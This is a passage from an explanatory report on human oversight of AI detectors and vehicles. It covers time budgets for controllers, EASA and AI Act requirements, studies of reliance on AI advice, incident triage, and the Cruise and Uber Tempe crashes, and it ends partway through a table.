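Two further objectives concern how these results reach the person using the system. Under EXP-19, the end user should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action, and under EXP-18, training and instructions should include procedures for responding. At the runway, the controller might receive a notice at 06:30 that the detector was outside its tested conditions. The procedure could be to check the ground radar before every landing until the notice disappeared. The controller would then have read the notice and checked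 the radar without hurry, before the 06:42 alarm.

### EASA's objectives for explanations

EASA's objectives for explaining outputs to end users start at Level 1B, where a system supports a decision, so they would probably apply to the runway detector only if it recommended a go-around.

The applicant first characterises the need for an explanation of each output relevant to the user's task (EXP-10). The explanation should be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11) and relevant, meaning that the user can assess from it whether the decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12). EASA suggests that an explanation might include the system's goal, the assumptions and context of its training, its usual way of reasoning, the circumstances it took into account, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. Most of these would take too long to read in the tower, but the data source might not. For example,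 "Camera only, nothing on radar" is five words long and lets the controller know where to look next.

Under EXP-13, an explanation's level of detail should suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. A long explanation may demand more attention than the user can give, while a very short one may leave the user not understanding the output. Users should also be able to adjust the detail where the system allows it (EXP-14). EASA says that a user who trusts the system might accept less detail, whereas one with little trust might ask for more. This may be what users want, but it is a poor guide to what they need, because a user who trusts the system too much is the most likely to miss a wrong output.

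EASA asks the applicant to define when the explanation will be available (EXP-15) and to let the user request an explanation or further details (EXP-16). If a system is about to lower an aircraft's landing gear, for example, the crew should know beforehand. For time-critical situations, EASA writes that "there will be no need or benefit" in getting an explanation in real time. The explanation can come afterwards. This appears to conflict with the guidance on EXP-13, which says that users in time-critical situations require concise explanations. Both can hold if the concise explanation contains only what the user must act on and the system gives its reasons after the landing.

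Designers of air traffic systems have reached similar conclusions. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a timeline on which controllers can replay an automated agent's decisions step by step. The paper recommends this level of detail for training and validation but describes it as an unnecessary burden in routine operations. In the European Commission's account of TAPAS, a project that tried out explanations with controllers, a team member says that beyond a certain point exhaustive explanations are too complex to add anything, and users "simply have to trust the underlying logic". That may be true of a live display, but it means that users are no longer checking the logic.

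EASA's substitute for a live explanation is "latent explainability", in which users learn in training how the system works and use that knowledge to interpret its outputs. A controller who has seen twenty false alarms from wet asphalt at sunrise can suspect a puddle at 06:42 without a heat map. But the same experience can teach a controller to ignore every alarm. If nine alarms in ten are false, that controller will usually be right, but will also ignore the alarms for real vehicles. Training should therefore teach which check to make in those conditions, as well as why false alarms occur.

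### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Most of the information goes into the instructions for use, which cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and human oversight measures. Where applicable, they also describe the system's technical capabilities for explaining its output. The airport would read this months before the alarm, so Article 13 contributes mainly to latent explainability.

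Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

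Neither article specifies how much time the overseer must have. EASA's objectives cover timing in more detail, but they are only guidance. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists both articles beside EASA's ethics objectives, with a note that overreliance is moving to the guidance on human factors. That placement is sensible because overreliance depends partly on the display and the time available.

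### Experiments with right and wrong advice

The experiments most useful to an operator report separately what people did when the system was right and when it was wrong. If the system is usually right, an explanation that makes people accept more of both its correct and incorrect advice will raise their overall accuracy without making them better at noticing its errors.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared advice given with and without a written rationale. When the advice was correct, the rationale raised the share of people who followed it from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. When the advice was wrong, 40.0 percent overrode it without a rationale and 37.7 percent with one, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. If explanations had the same effect in the tower, operators would be more likely to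 act on the 99 true alarms, but there would be no measurable difference in how often they rejected the 999 false ones.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared a prediction alone with predictions accompanied by three kinds of text. The kind of text affected how much people relied on the system, but not how accurate their decisions were or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. People relied on correct predictions more than on incorrect ones, and this difference was clearest when they saw the prediction alone. The most persuasive text also slowed them down considerably. Timing began only once the whole explanation had appeared, so an operator who had to wait for the text would lose more time than the study measured.

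Advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutoring decisions to experienced tutors and to members of the public. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more errors than a control group who worked without them. Expertise gave modest protection. When the suggestion was only a label, tutors were wrong on 66 percent of these questions and the public on 75.5 percent. Highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect.

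In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. They rejected correct suggestions about half the time and accepted incorrect ones about a third of the time. People without experience of AI were misled most often by text, and people with experience by bar charts, so an airport could not assume that a display that suited its engineers would be safe for its controllers.

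Two older experiments had similar results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had about 1,600 online workers judge the sentiment of reviews or answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but showing explanations alongside the AI's confidence did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

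*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0 percent. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when its predictions came with heat maps over the chest X-ray. Deliberately biased models, one of which favoured pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. That difference was not statistically significant, so the heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from a model that was using the wrong information. Two thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, which suggests that they lacked some of the knowledge that EASA expects training to provide.

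### The effect of time pressure

Few of these participants had to hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affects experts. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. On both occasions, the experts had a time limit for half of the images.

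The AI improved performance overall and offset some of the harm done by the time limit. But in about 7 percent of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. The time limit made these errors larger but not more frequent. Experts also relied more on the AI when time was short.

A common way to measure reliance of this kind is the weight of advice:

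weight = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 30 percent, sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and settles on 45 percent, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate, and that its influence grew under time pressure. Giving the AI this much weight can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually sensible. But a controller can't average their own judgment with a runway alarm, because they must decide whether or not to send the aircraft around.

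*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), from the same research group, also found that time pressure tended to lower pathologists' confidence in their decisions and increase their reliance on the model. But Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less, and suggest that the effect depends on the task. They also found that more experienced experts relied on the model less. A tower controller, who practises quick decisions every day, may therefore respond differently from a pathologist who normally has more time.

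### Trials with air traffic controllers

Trials with air traffic controllers are closer to the runway case, although most have involved aircraft in cruise. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) reports a trial from the MAHALO project with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, and analyses data from 32 of them. A simulated system detected two aircraft on converging paths and recommended a new heading for one of them. The controller could accept or change the heading, and the Swedish group could also reject it.

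The researchers varied the advice and the information displayed with it. The advice matched the individual controller's usual solutions, matched the group's, or came from a model that optimised the route without regard to anyone's preferences. The display showed the recommended heading alone, added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, or added both the diagram and text stating how far apart the aircraft would pass. Each controller completed 18 runs, covering all nine combinations in each of two traffic scenarios.

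The amount of information had no significant overall effect on any measure, including acceptance, workload and response time. Responses tended to be slightly worse with more information, although the researchers had expected them to be better. They suggest that the extra detail made it easier to disagree. A controller who can see that the aircraft will pass 6.6 nautical miles apart can compare that distance with their preferred margin.

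The researchers divided the Italian controllers according to how close their usual margins were to the optimised advice. In one scenario with the fullest display, controllers with similar margins typically left the recommended separation unchanged, while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. This is a modest success if the aim is to help controllers check the advice, because the display gave them a number they could judge for themselves, though it looks like a failure of transparency if the aim is acceptance. The trial cannot show whether controllers would have detected a dangerous recommendation, because the sample was small and the advice differed from their preferences without being unsafe.

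*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) addresses that question more directly. Controllers watched two automated agents manage a simulated sector and commented aloud. The display marked the aircraft that an agent treated as relevant to its decision. In one case, an agent was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one. A controller pointed out that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At 12 knots, an aircraft takes five minutes to close a gap of one nautical mile.

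The controllers could diagnose the error because the display showed them something they already knew how to assess. A map of the network's internal activity would not have let them do this. However, these exploratory sessions recorded comments instead of measuring performance, and the controllers were watching the traffic without having to direct it.

### Explanation, confidence or the camera picture

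The runway system could add an explanation, a confidence figure or the live camera picture to its warning. The example in the table is a detector error caused by a puddle.

| Kind of help | What it tells the controller | What happens with the puddle |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation, such as a heat map | Which part of the image supposedly raised the score | It may mark the puddle, and the controller has to recognise that the marked area is not a vehicle |
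| Calibrated confidence | How often alarms with this score are right | It may be high, since the same model produced it |
| Live camera picture | What is on the runway | It shows a puddle, if the picture is clear enough |

The camera picture is the best of the three for catching an individual wrong output, because the controller can judge it without relying on the model. A heat map may be unfaithful, and even a faithful one only describes the detector's behavior. A confidence score describes a group of alarms and cannot show which of them are false. It is still useful, and in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, showing confidence alone worked as well as showing it with an explanation. The airport can also use the score to decide which alarms to display, if it first corrects the score for the rarity of vehicles.

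This ranking is based more on reasoning than on direct tests, because none of these experiments compared all three among controllers under time pressure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats evidence and explanations as separate kinds of help and measures how often people use an AI's predictions when given them, but it studies language models.

Jabbour and colleagues' results also weaken the case for direct evidence somewhat. Their clinicians had the X-ray and the patient's history, and the biased models still misled them. But that evidence was hard to interpret. The clinicians were wrong in about a quarter of cases even without AI, so a confident prediction could easily outweigh their own reading. A controller can recognise a fire truck in a clear picture at a glance. In fog, or with a small vehicle at the far end of the runway, the picture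 is harder to interpret, and the controller may think they see a vehicle because of the warning.

The display's design can reduce this risk. The picture should appear with the warning, already enlarged around the suspected vehicle, so that the controller doesn't spend three seconds finding the right camera. A thin box is better than a coloured heat map, which may cover the object. The picture is not a fully independent check, because a smear on the lens or glare from the sun affects both the detector and the controller. With 10 seconds, the controller could look at the picture and then at the ground radar or out of the window, neither of which shares the camera's faults.

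### Is a person with ten seconds exercising oversight?

One could object that none of this is oversight, because the controller cannot find out why the detector raised the alarm and may not have time to check whether it is right. On this view, the airport has put a person between the detector and the pilot mainly so that someone can take the blame.

The objection is correct about the alarm at 700 metres. A controller with no time to check an alarm is only passing it on, so the airport's safety case should not count that controller as a safeguard against false alarms. It should assess the detector as though the warning went straight to the pilot. EASA similarly says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The time budget is a practical way to answer that question.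 If alarms usually come when the aircraft is within 700 metres, the role is unrealistic, however good the display.

At 1,400 metres the objection is much weaker. The controller can check the runway for a vehicle and disregard the alarm if the runway is plainly clear. Article 14 requires an overseer to be able to interpret an output correctly and to override it. Doing so does not always require knowing how the model produced the output. A pilot, for example, can reject a faulty altitude reading by comparing it with a second instrument, without knowing why the first one failed.

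People also exercise oversight before and after an alarm. The airport's managers choose the threshold, decide when controllers must stop relying on the detector, and set the rule for alarms that nobody can check. They have weeks to examine test results before making these decisions, and can revise the decisions when records show that the false alarms come mainly on wet mornings. This counts as oversight only if the managers have the authority to switch the detector off and do look at the records; otherwise the controller bears responsibility for the managers' choices.

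Controllers can check a false alarm more easily than a missed vehicle. An alarm prompts a check, and a go-around is a safe response when the check is inconclusive. When the detector missed the fire truck at 07:10, nothing on the screen prompted the controller to check, and without an alarm there was no explanation or confidence figure to examine. If controllers come to treat a blank screen as proof that the runway is clear, they may stop looking out of the window. The airport therefore needs to keep the visual check before each landing as a separate duty and tell controllers whenever the detector is outside its tested conditions.

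## What must an incident team establish in the first minutes and hours?

The controller who saw the fire truck at 07:10 delayed a departure and then phoned the airport's duty manager. The detector had raised no alarm and was still running. The duty manager's team must now carry out triage, the first assessment after an incident, to decide what probably happened, who is still at risk and what to stop. The team can leave the full cause to investigators, who will have months to find it.

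### The order of the questions

Questions about danger come first, because the team can act on the answers without knowing the cause.

| Question | Quickest evidence | Answer for the fire truck |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone still in danger? | A direct look at the hazard, from the window, on the ground radar or by radio | The truck has left, but an aircraft lands in six minutes and the detector may miss another vehicle |
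| Do other units run the same model? | A list of installations, with the hash of each one's weights, code and settings | A camera at the other end of the runway and a second airport run the same version |
| Where did the fault lie? | The log of scores, then the recorded frame | In the model |
| Should the airport continue, restrict, roll back or stop? | The conditions in which other misses occurred, and the protection that remains without the detector | Restrict it to a dry runway |

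The team can deal with the first question in a minute by telling controllers not to treat a blank screen as evidence that the runway is clear until further notice. This adds little work, because controllers already have to check the runway by eye.

The team should then save the evidence before anyone restarts the detector. At 500 MB a second, two minutes of frames take 15 seconds to copy and the whole 24-hour store takes three hours, so the team should copy the frames showing the truck first.

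The second airport also needs a warning before anyone knows the cause. Its controllers can act knowing only that the detector missed a stationary fire truck on a wet runway for 40 seconds.

### Finding the faulty stage

Each frame passes from the camera through image correction to the model, and the model's score passes through the alarm logic to the screen and the controller. The log of scores is in the middle of this chain, so checking it first rules out about half the possibilities. If the log showed a score above 0.7 but the screen showed no warning, the fault would be after the model. The truck never scored above 0.55, so if the alarm threshold was still 0.7, the fault is in the model or before it.

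| Possible location | Quickest evidence | What the team finds |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The raw frame, compared with what a witness saw | The truck is sharp and in full view |
| Input | The frame as the model received it, and the checks on operating conditions | The truck is still clear, and the checks raised no warning |
| Model | A replay of the same version on that frame | The score is 0.55 again |
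| Downstream logic | The scores, the alarm log and the approved threshold | The threshold was 0.7, so the logic correctly raised no alarm |
| Human interaction | Recordings of the screen and the controller's voice | The controller had no warning to miss |
| Attack | Hashes of the approved files, and records of who logged in | The files match and nobody unexpected logged in |

This places the fault in the model without explaining it. The cause might be the truck's colour, its reflection in the water or a gap in the training data.

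An attack should be the last explanation the team rules out. Matching hashes show that nobody changed the files after approval, but somebody could have tampered with the training data earlier. Attackers may also imitate ordinary faults. *C-RE-ACT* (Baguer, Salvat Lozano and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker on a mobile network who keeps delays within the range that normal congestion produces, so that the case goes to the maintenance team and the security team never sees it. The airport should keep its access records and inform its security staff even when a fault looks much more likely.

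### Continue, restrict, roll back or stop

The team needs to know whether the miss was isolated before it can choose a response. Suppose the ground radar recorded 11 other vehicles on the runway in the past fortnight. The detector raised an alarm for all nine that crossed a dry runway and for neither of the two that crossed after this morning's rain began. If the detector normally misses one vehicle in 100, and misses are independent, it would miss both by chance once in 10,000 times. The calculation excludes the fire truck because the team checked the records only after the detector missed it.

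Continuing to use the detector as before would be reasonable only if the miss was one of the errors the airport had already accepted, and two further misses in the rain suggest that it was not. Restricting the detector to dry conditions fits the evidence, provided someone is responsible for deciding when the runway is wet. Stopping its use is simpler and would be the right choice if the team had found no pattern.

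Rolling back means reinstalling an earlier version. Within minutes, the team can run that version on the saved frames of the three missed vehicles. Even if it detects all three, this check would not measure its false alarms, so the team would also need the results of its original tests.

Restarting a detector with fixed parameters is unlikely to help, even temporarily, because it would still give the same truck the same score. By contrast, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment service whose new release gradually fills the computer's memory. Restarting that service brings temporary relief, while returning to the old release removes the cause.

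A runway detector is easy to switch off because the controllers can work without it. A driverless car can't simply be switched off in traffic, and its software may have to choose between stopping at once and pulling over, a choice that one car's software got wrong in San Francisco in 2023.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossed against a red signal and paused in the road. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and the driver fled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped briefly, then moved forward and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

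Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. Exponent relied on data from Cruise to reconstruct the following sequence, timed from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. The Cruise car, in the next lane, has correctly identified both |
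| −0.8 s | The pedestrian lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 s | The software correctly classifies her for the last time |
| −0.25 s | The software begins to brake and steer because it detects something ahead |
| 0 s | The car hits her at about 30 km/h |
| +1.8 s | The car stops for less than 0.1 seconds, then moves off to pull over |
| +3.8 s | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's movement |
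| +5.8 s | The software registers a fault because one wheel has turned by a different amount from the others, and it orders an immediate stop |
| +8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The software had predicted that the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide, but not that either would enter the Cruise car's lane. Exponent thought that the second collision might have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. But an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

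The car drove on because its software classed the collision as a side impact, which triggered a move to the edge of the road instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. Just before impact, the laser sensors that the collision system relied on detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software miscalculated her position. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not class its position as a place to stop.

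The sensor's view, the tracking, the response rule and the map combined to cause the dragging, so a triage form that allowed only one faulty stage would have been misleading. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The error that mattered was in locating the pedestrian. The classifier had also stopped recognising her consistently, and an engineer who looked only for the first visible error would probably have blamed it. Exponent found that the inconsistent classification made no difference to the second movement, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian.

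### What Cruise's staff knew, hour by hour

The times below come from the filing by Cruise, supplemented by Luu, whose notes on Quinn Emanuel's report reproduce its timeline.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:29 | The car hits the pedestrian |
| 21:32 | The car transmits a 14-second video that ends before the dragging |
| From about 21:40 | Contractors reach the scene. One takes over 100 photographs and videos, some showing a trail of blood along the car's path |
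| 23:31 | Cruise raises the incident to its highest severity and pages up to 200 more employees |
| 00:53 | Cruise publishes a statement that the Nissan caused the accident. Its authors do not yet know about the dragging |
| 02:14 | The full 45-second video, which shows the dragging, becomes available, but nobody receives a notification |
| 03:45 | Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, tells a chat channel of 77 people that the car drove on for one or two car lengths after stopping |
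| 06:00 | More than 100 people join a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging |
| 06:28 | Staff receive a link to the full video |
| 06:45 | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide not to correct the public statement |
| 12:05 to 12:40 | Engineers present a chart of the car's movements and raise the question of grounding the fleet |

Wood used data sent to the remote assistance centre to work out the second movement in just over six hours. By that afternoon, the engineers had a detailed account of what the car did, but Exponent's analysis of why it did so took until December.

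Quinn Emanuel reported that Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against grounding the fleet. They thought there wasn't enough data to justify it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt called the accident an "edge case". It was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving.

That record of one event in five million miles was weaker evidence than it sounds, because a standard 95 percent interval puts the true rate anywhere between one in about 0.9 million miles and one in about 200 million. The engineers also couldn't tell from the average what a car would do if another pedestrian were trapped beneath it, and they already had reason to think it might drive on. According to Luu, Cruise recalled 950 systems a month later. As an intermediate option, Cruise could have made the cars stay where they stopped after any contact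 with a person, although this would have failed whenever a car did not detect the contact.

### What the regulators saw

On 3 October, Cruise's staff briefed officials in four meetings. They planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. Wood played it from home over a poor internet connection.

- **The mayor's office.** Wood played the video twice, with interruptions. The official asked nothing about the dragging, and Cruise's staff did not mention it.
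- **The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).** The federal road-safety agency had asked beforehand how the car behaved after the impact and whether it could tell that a pedestrian was trapped. The video froze or went blank. At one point Wood paused it after the impact to answer questions and never resumed. In a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer had called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly", but nobody raised it with the agency. Cruise sent the full video that afternoon.
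- **California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).** Most of the Cruise employees present recalled that Wood played the full video. The department said that the footage ended when the car first stopped. A forensic examination of Wood's computer could not settle the matter. The department received its own copy ten days later.
- **San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments.** The video played properly, and the officials noticed the dragging and asked about it.

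At that time, NHTSA also required written reports within one, ten and 30 days, covering events before, during and after the crash. Cruise made a paralegal mostly responsible for the first two. Neither mentioned the dragging, which he said he did not know about when he wrote the first. The third report included it after GM pressed for this.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

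### The commissioned report and the settlements

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, errors of judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The firm said the evidence it had seen did not establish that anyone intended to mislead regulators. It reasoned that Cruise was unlikely to have planned to hide the full video from one agency when it had sent it to another within hours.

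Cruise and GM were clients of the firm, which interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

In September 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). In November, federal prosecutors charged the company with providing a false record to NHTSA, intending to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. Cruise admitted this and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back the case while the company meets certain conditions, has a three-year term, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise also had to cooperate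 with further investigations and send prosecutors annual reports, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

Cruise's admission of intent is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion. On the written reports, the admission deserves more weight than the conclusion because Cruise made it against its own interest, although companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial. The admission does not settle what the DMV saw on 3 October.

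### Failures of evidence and failures of disclosure

The car's recorder did its job. The 45-second video showed the dragging, and the wheel and traction data agreed with it. Cruise's failures of evidence concerned how quickly it found and used what it had:

- The video was available for more than four hours before anyone knew, because the system sent a notification only when all the car's data had been processed.
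- The contractor did not upload his photographs from the scene. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead, which he took to be a way of protecting the pedestrian's privacy.
- Nobody interviewed the remote assistance staff until the following week. According to an interviewer's notes, one of them had been able to "see and hear the bumps".
- The incident database showed who had opened it but not who had viewed which photographs, so Quinn Emanuel could not establish exactly who had seen the evidence of dragging.

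These delays help explain the inaccurate statements made overnight, but not the later failures to disclose, since the briefings began hours after the crisis meeting. Staff continued to tell reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The briefing teams knew or should have known otherwise, but none of them volunteered the information.

Some cases fall between the two. The paralegal did not know about the dragging beforehand, and two of the executives who briefed officials said they didn't either, although scores of their colleagues knew. A short, dated list of established facts that everyone had to read before speaking or writing to an authority might have helped them, but better recording would not have.

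Custody of the evidence also matters. The police let Cruise take the car away instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of the 14-second video. Cruise therefore controlled the only complete recording while officials were forming their first view of the crash.

### What a team can know by each deadline

Reporting rules set different deadlines, and their clocks start at different moments.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock | What the team can usually know |
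|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days, or 10 for a death, or 2 for a widespread infringement or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the serious incident | By day 2, what happened and who else is exposed; by day 10 or 15, the probable stage of the fault and the results of replays |
| NHTSA's standing order, as amended in June 2025 | 5 days for serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital | The company receives notice of the crash | The full sequence of events, with a provisional cause |
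| US medical device reporting, 21 CFR Part 803 | 30 calendar days for manufacturers, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent a risk of substantial harm | The manufacturer learns of information suggesting that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | By day 5, why action is urgent; by day 30, whether similar cases have occurred, though possibly not the cause |

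The AI Act's reporting periods are maximums. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and may send an incomplete report first. The table gives Article 73 as the EU adopted it in 2024. Either that article or the American order may have changed since the dates shown, so an organisation should check the current wording when it writes its incident plan.

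The older, stricter version of NHTSA's order required Cruise to report within one day. The company filed its report about 17 hours after the crash, when more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, so more time would not have made the report complete. A five-day deadline gives a conscientious company time to check its facts, but it may also delay the agency's questions by four days.

Article 73 also affects the choice between rolling back and stopping. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider should therefore copy the model, settings and memory before trying a fix.

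The fire truck incident would not trigger Article 73, because nobody suffered harm and the article does not apply directly to civil aviation. The airport would instead come under Regulation 376/2014, the EU's rules on reporting aviation occurrences, which cover near misses and generally allow 72 hours to report.

### Automated triage tools

Software that reads the logs and proposes a cause could save an incident team a lot of time. Researchers described several such tools in 2026, mostly for telecommunications and computing.

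C-RE-ACT, the mobile network tool from Baguer and colleagues, estimates which measurements influence which others and ranks the possible causes. A language model then drafts a report recommending where to start and what to check to decide which team should take the case. The researchers introduced delays or packet losses into a test network in 140 experiments. The true cause was among the tool's top three in 89 percent of cases, so a team that checked only those three would have missed it in about one case in nine. The tool classified delays correctly 83 percent of the time and packet losses 84 percent.

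*JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool on 66 real incidents from industry. The tool records the evidence, competing hypotheses, contradictions and next checks. It scored 57.7 for its final answers and 50.5 for its process, compared with 51.0 and 44.0 for a version that kept no such record. It left four cases unfinished, compared with one for the other version, which may be an advantage if the evidence did not justify a conclusion. It also took 45 percent longer and processed 42 percent more text, so some of the improvement may have come from extra work. The scores measure agreement with reference accounts, which the paper calls "silver", and do not give the share of causes correctly identified.

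Drafting the incident summary is a separate task. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) interviewed 15 people who write, review or approve reports on cyberattacks. Their criteria for a good report include a clear conclusion, specific and prioritised actions, and explicit assumptions. Okada, Oba and Yanai warn that automatically generated reports often contain inaccurate information.

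None of these results shows that a tool makes incidents end sooner or do less harm. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only advised a person, six could gather evidence by themselves, and two could change the running service. No controlled trial in live operation had compared either of these two with ordinary practice.

Some parts of incident response for computing services do not carry over to a runway or a road. Computing services produce many incidents to learn from, while an airport may have one serious miss in a year. Engineers can often reverse a mistaken change to a web service, but not a collision. Some of the best evidence is also outside the logs, as in the Cruise case, where a contractor photographed the road.

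The most serious difference is that a learned component can fail while every measurement of its condition looks normal. When the detector missed the fire truck, the processor, memory and camera could all have been working properly. Tools that look for unusual measurements may also flag a consequence of the failure instead of its cause. According to Luu, the Cruise car's software flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor because one wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg. A tool that ranked the car's readings by abnormality might well have put that sensor first, and a mechanic could have replaced it without fixing the problem.

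### Showing the evidence and the rejected alternatives

A team can catch such an error only if the tool shows what its answer rests on. In JustDiag, each hypothesis has claims that the available evidence can support, contradict or leave undecided. The score of a hypothesis *h* is

Score(h) = Σ [Sup(c, h) − Con(c, h)]

where the sum runs over its claims *c*, and Sup and Con count the assessments for and against each one. For the fire truck, with one assessment for each claim, the record might look like this.

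| Hypothesis | Claim | Assessment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses vehicles on a wet runway | A replay gives the same low score | Supported | 2 |
| | Other vehicles in the rain also scored low | Supported | |
| The camera was obscured | The truck is unclear in the raw frame | Contradicted | −1 |
| Someone tampered with the model | The files differ from the approved ones | Contradicted | −1 |
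| | Someone altered the training data | Undecided | |

The totals alone could mislead the team. A tool could raise the first score to 4 by splitting each supported claim in two, and the undecided claim about the training data does not affect any score. Bi and colleagues do not present the score as a probability. The duty manager needs to see the claims to notice that nobody has checked the training data and to know which result would change the decision. For example, if the raw frame came from a different camera, the second hypothesis would be open again.

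The same applies to a summary that a person writes. Cruise's communications staff drafted the line about the "complete stop" at 00:16, when the longest video available to them cut off before the dragging. Colleagues were still sending the line to reporters hours later, and the company did not remove it until 13 October. If the line had carried a note that it was based on a 14-second video, anyone who had seen the 45-second version would have known to check the line.

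## What can investigators establish weeks or months later?

The airport's incident team restricted the detector to a dry runway without knowing why it had missed the fire truck. An investigator who takes over the case has months to find out, and can run experiments that nobody had time for that morning. Investigators had that kind of time, and unusually full records, after a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

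### The Tempe crash, second by second

The car was a Volvo to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added driving software, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, the car was travelling at about 70 km/h on a lit street with no crosswalk at that point.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's outputs.

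| Seconds before impact | Label given to the pedestrian | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | The radar detected her about 107 metres ahead |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | The lidar detected her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Nothing |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Nothing |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, switching several times | Stationary and along the left lane, switching | Nothing |
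| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Nothing |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her was no longer possible, and the software began to hold back the brakes |
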